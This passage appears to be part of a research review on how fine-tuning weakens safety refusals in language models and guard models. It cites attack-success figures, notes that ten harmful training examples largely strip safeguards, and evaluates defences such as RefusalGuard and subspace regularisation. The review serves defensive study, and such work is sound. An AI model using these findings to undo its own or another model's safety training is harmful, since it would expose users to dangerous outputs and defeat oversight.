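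The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the near-perfect separation at the request may partly reflect style, as in Fomin's tests. On requests from other collections, the probe in the weakened models kept a median of 0.84 of its separation at the request and 0.46 just before the answer. Separation still fell more just before the answer, but it also fell somewhat at the request.

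Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested causes more directly by copying activations between an aligned model and a version fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples. For the same harmful prompt, they replaced one layer's activations in one model with those from the other and measured whether words of refusal or compliance became more probable. They conclude that the final layer has the most control over whether the model refuses or complies. This is limited evidence about where the change begins, because the final layer's output directly determines the first word. The change probably begins earlier, since Cao and colleagues could already see it halfway through the layers in five of their eight models.

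Both studies suggest that lost refusals should be easy to restore. Guo and colleagues report that a few safety examples brought them back, and that a fixed prefix in the style of a refusal cut attack success by 50% without retraining. Neither method would give the model much new knowledge about harm. Bianchi and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples to teach refusals in the first place.

### Which data do the damage

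Instruction datasets cover many kinds of request and nearly always follow each one with a direct answer. A model trained on them may learn to start answering whatever the user asks, while a model trained on maths problems learns this only for maths. This explanation fits most of the results in the table but not OLMo's loss of refusals after maths training.

Other researchers have found that maths data can do more harm. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with ordinary LoRA, and 36% of AdvBench attacks then succeeded. Cao and colleagues trained the same model on the same dataset and measured 0.3% harmful compliance, using a test that also drew on AdvBench. After training on MedQA, the figures were 35% and about 1%. Different training settings or judges might explain these gaps, but with gaps this large, a company can't assume that maths or medical data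 are safe.

The effect of fine-tuning on safety may also depend on how similar the new data is to the safety training data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 2 base models in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They took about 7,700 examples of harmful prompts with safe replies and ranked them by how similar a model's representations of them were to its representations of the fine-tuning data. They safety-trained some models on the 5,000 most similar examples and others on the 5,000 least similar, then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that were unsafe after fine-tuning.

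| Safety examples | 7B, Alpaca | 7B, SAMSum | 13B, Alpaca | 13B, SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 most similar | 44.7 | 39.0 | 52.8 | 80.3 |
| 5,000 at random | 41.3 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 76.3 |
| 5,000 least similar | 39.7 | 35.7 | 48.7 | 70.0 |
| All, about 7,700 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 38.0 | 53.3 |

Safety training on the examples least similar to the later task always produced safer models than training on the most similar ones, by 3.3 to 10.3 points. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety training is easier to overwrite when its data is narrow and close to the later task. But part of the largest gap existed before the later fine-tuning, when the 13-billion-parameter models gave unsafe answers an average of 16.7% of the time with the most similar safety data and 10.3% with the least similar.

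Using all the safety examples worked better than choosing among them, lowering the unsafe share by 6 to 17 points more than using only the 5,000 least similar examples. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the damage depends on the structure of the new task rather than on similarity.

Fine-tuning also seems to reduce safety more when the answers are unfamiliar to the model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) replaced the answers in Alpaca and Dolly with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B. Fine-tuning that model on its own answers reduced its safety far less than fine-tuning it on the original ones, and one pass through Dolly with its own answers even made it safer. The questions and the training procedure were the same, so the unfamiliar content or style of the original answers probably caused most of the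 loss of safety. The finding has limited practical use, because a company usually fine-tunes a model to change its answers.

### How procedure changes the measured damage

A single fine-tuning run can give a misleading result. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, each on two datasets and with five random seeds, and tested them on 440 unsafe instructions. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, Llama-3.2-1B followed 73% of the instructions with one seed and 82% with another, although the training data and every other setting were the same.

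Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, made the Llama models follow more unsafe instructions on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. At temperatures above zero, even repeated tests of an unchanged model gave different scores.

The choice of seed also affected results in the larger study. For a given model and dataset, Cao and colleagues found that the highest and lowest of the three seeds differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-14B complied with 10%, 13% or 36% of harmful requests after training on Code-Alpaca, depending on the seed. Someone who ran only the seed that gave 10% might have concluded that the training was fairly safe.

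A count of compliant answers also does not measure how harmful they are. Fraser and colleagues used Perspective to score the toxicity of answers to hate-speech requests. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Mistral's compliant answers scored higher. The scores of Llama's compliant answers changed much less, although Llama complied more often, and some of those answers were essentially harmless.

### Does size protect?

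Among the Qwen3 models, larger size seems to help modestly. In the LoRA runs that weakened refusals, harmful compliance was 23–34% at 8 billion parameters, 13–36% at 14 billion and 13–22% at 32 billion. These ranges exclude two 14-billion-parameter runs in which compliance rose by less than 10 points. Averaged over all nine runs on instruction data, compliance was 27%, 19% and 17%. Without the 36% run, the 14-billion-parameter average would also be 17%, so there is no clear gain beyond 14 billion parameters.

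These models differ in training as well as size. Their developer trained the two smaller ones by distillation from larger Qwen3 models, and the 32-billion-parameter one with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues also used the same LoRA rank for every model, so the trained update was proportionally smaller in the larger models and may have disturbed them less.

Models of the same size differed more than models of different sizes. After fine-tuning on the three instruction datasets, the average rate was 27% for Qwen3-8B, 44% for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Ministral-8B, which had started from a much higher rate. Gemma-3-12B averaged 16%, slightly below the much larger Qwen3-32B. *aiXamine* (2026), a broader comparison of safety, security and privacy, also reports that models built from the same base can have very different safety profiles depending on their later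 training, and concludes that training strategy matters more than scale alone.

Evidence from other models gives little support to the idea that larger models keep their safety training better. Hsiung and colleagues trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on the same full set of safety examples. Fine-tuning on Alpaca then raised the share of unsafe responses by 29 percentage points for both models. Fine-tuning on SAMSum raised it by 26 points for the smaller model and 44 for the larger.

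Larger models were almost as vulnerable as smaller ones to fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data. Asif and Amiri found that after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, AdvBench attacks succeeded 74% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 71% against the 14-billion-parameter version. For Gemma 2, the rates were 72% at 2 billion parameters and 69% at 9 billion. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmful fine-tuning removed the safeguards of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and of GPT-4.

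The effect of benign fine-tuning on today's largest general models is less certain. Cao and colleagues tested no model above 32 billion parameters. They tested one model that reasons before it answers, but fine-tuning on instruction data made it almost stop reasoning, so its refusals before and after fine-tuning were not comparable.

### Guard models that are themselves fine-tuned

The models discussed so far answer users. A company may also want to fine-tune its guard, for example so that it works better in the company's field. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 Alpaca examples. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and used keywords to classify each output as a refusal, compliance or neither.

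| Guard | Refusals before | Refusals after | Neither before | Neither after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0, 2B | 85% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 35% | 5% | 65% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 5% | 15% | 90% | 75% |

Hossain and colleagues explain the collapse of Granite Guardian with their specialization hypothesis, which holds that a guard stores the difference between harmful and harmless text in a few directions in its activations. This is efficient, but training that disturbs those directions can destroy the guard's ability to tell the two apart. A general model would spread the same information more widely and lose less of it. If the hypothesis is right, relying on small specialists for safety is risky whenever someone might retrain them.

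The evidence for it is weak, partly because the test had only 20 prompts. Each prompt counts for five percentage points, so WildGuard's fall from 35% to 5% was from seven refusals to one.

Counting refusals is also a poor way to test a guard. These models output labels such as "unsafe", and a correct label may contain no words of refusal. Before any fine-tuning, 90% of Llama Guard's outputs counted as neither refusal nor compliance, and its refusal rate rose after the fine-tuning that supposedly damaged it. The researchers did not measure whether the guard still labels harmful and harmless prompts correctly, which is what matters to its users.

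Some of Granite Guardian's results could come from a broken run. After fine-tuning, the distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was 0.00 to two decimal places, and so was the similarity between its new and original activations. Even a badly damaged model would normally produce slightly different activations for different prompts. A numerical error that made the software record every activation as zero would give the same results.

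Hossain and colleagues also report that 77% of the change in Granite Guardian's activations lay along the safety directions. If the new activations were all zero, that figure would describe only the original model, not where fine-tuning damaged it. The zeros may still be genuine, but we would need a repeat run with another seed to trust them.

The comparison with general models is also indirect. The paper compares Granite Guardian's 85-point fall with a fall of about 55 points that it attributes to Qi and colleagues, who used different models and a different test. General models can lose more than 55 points. In one of Cao and colleagues' full-parameter fine-tuning runs, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 0.7% to 84.4%.

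Alpaca is also an odd choice for adapting a guard, because it trains the guard to answer instructions instead of labelling them. A company would more likely use labelled examples from its own field. Such training did not harm ExpGuard's general skill, though Liu and colleagues' results show that narrow fine-tuning can make a small model lose other skills. Whether guards lose skills more easily than general models is unknown. Testing this would require fine-tuning a guard and its base model on the same data and comparing their accuracy on labelled prompts.

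### Protecting safety during fine-tuning

Since fine-tuning seems to change only part of what a model does with a harmful request, researchers have tried to protect that part. RefusalGuard, despite its name, is a way of training an answering model and not a guard model. Asif and Amiri first find the directions in the original model's activations that are associated with refusal. They then freeze the model's parameters and train small added modules that edit its activations to suit the new task. A penalty discourages edits along the refusal directions:

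loss = task loss + λ × (size of the edit along the refusal directions)²

The modules can still change the activations in every other direction. The table compares RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA after benign fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
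| GSM8K (maths) | 36.0 | 3.5 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 35.0 | 4.0 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| OpenOrca (general instructions) | 37.0 | 4.8 | 82.7 | 80.4 |

Most of the protection seems to come from the penalty rather than from the switch to editing activations. In a separate test, Asif and Amiri trained the same kind of modules with no penalty, and attacks succeeded 41% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the rate was 12%, and the task score fell only from 0.781 to 0.772. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced attack success to 7%, the same as before fine-tuning, but lowered the task score to 0.749.

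RefusalGuard reduced accuracy more when the training data included harmful examples. With ten of them in the data, it held AdvBench attack success to 0.9%, compared with 70.5% for LoRA, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K was 67% instead of 76%.

Hossain and colleagues protect guards with a similar method called subspace regularisation. They identify the directions that best separate harmful from harmless prompts in the original guard, then penalise changes along those directions during fine-tuning. The penalty is heavier for directions in which the activations are strongest, and its overall strength increases when the new task conflicts with it. With this protection, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts instead of none. WildGuard refused 20% instead of 5%, compared with 35% before fine-tuning.

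These figures come from the same 20 prompts as the collapse, so the same doubts apply. In a larger test of harmful answers written by WildGuard, the protection cut attack success from 17.1% to 3.6%, below the original 9.2%. But that test measures how the guard behaves when someone uses it as a chatbot. The paper also does not report how well the protected guards learned the new task, so it is unclear whether the protection impaired that learning.

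A simpler remedy, which requires no access to activations, is to include safety examples in the new training data, as Bianchi and colleagues did with Alpaca. Hsiung and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter model that had received all their safety data. When safety examples made up 3% of the new data, the unsafe share after fine-tuning was 21.7% instead of 32.3% for Alpaca, and 2.7% instead of 29.7% for SAMSum. Scores on the new tasks hardly changed, but the safety benefit depends heavily on the task.

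### Leaving the guard alone

All of these remedies rely on the people who fine-tune the model to apply them. A separate guard avoids this dependence because retraining the answering model does not change the guard's parameters, so the guard still gives the same verdict on the same text. This is a strong argument for using a separate guard when customers will fine-tune the answering model, provided that the operator keeps the guard in place and nobody retrains it as well. A company that needs different rules can often change the guard's written policy or threshold instead of retraining it, within the limits described in the previous section.

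Fine-tuning the answering model has the least effect on a guard that checks requests, because users' requests don't necessarily change when the model does. A guard that checks replies may make more mistakes if the fine-tuned model writes in a new style, which is an ordinary distribution shift.

Probes are a partial exception, because they depend on the answering model's activations. Cao and colleagues suggest reading those activations at the last token of the request, where a threshold set on the original model kept working after benign fine-tuning. But even in the original models, probes using that threshold caught only 27–51% of harmful requests from datasets they had not been trained on.

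An unchanged guard also cannot make up for an answering model that refuses fewer harmful requests. Suppose users send 10,000 harmful requests and the guard catches 90%, leaving 1,000 for the answering model. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests, so about 7 would succeed. After Alpaca training, the model complied with 47% on average, so about 470 would succeed. This assumes that the answering model is as likely to comply with the requests the guard misses as with the rest. To keep the total at 7, the guard would have to catch about 99.85% of harmful requests.
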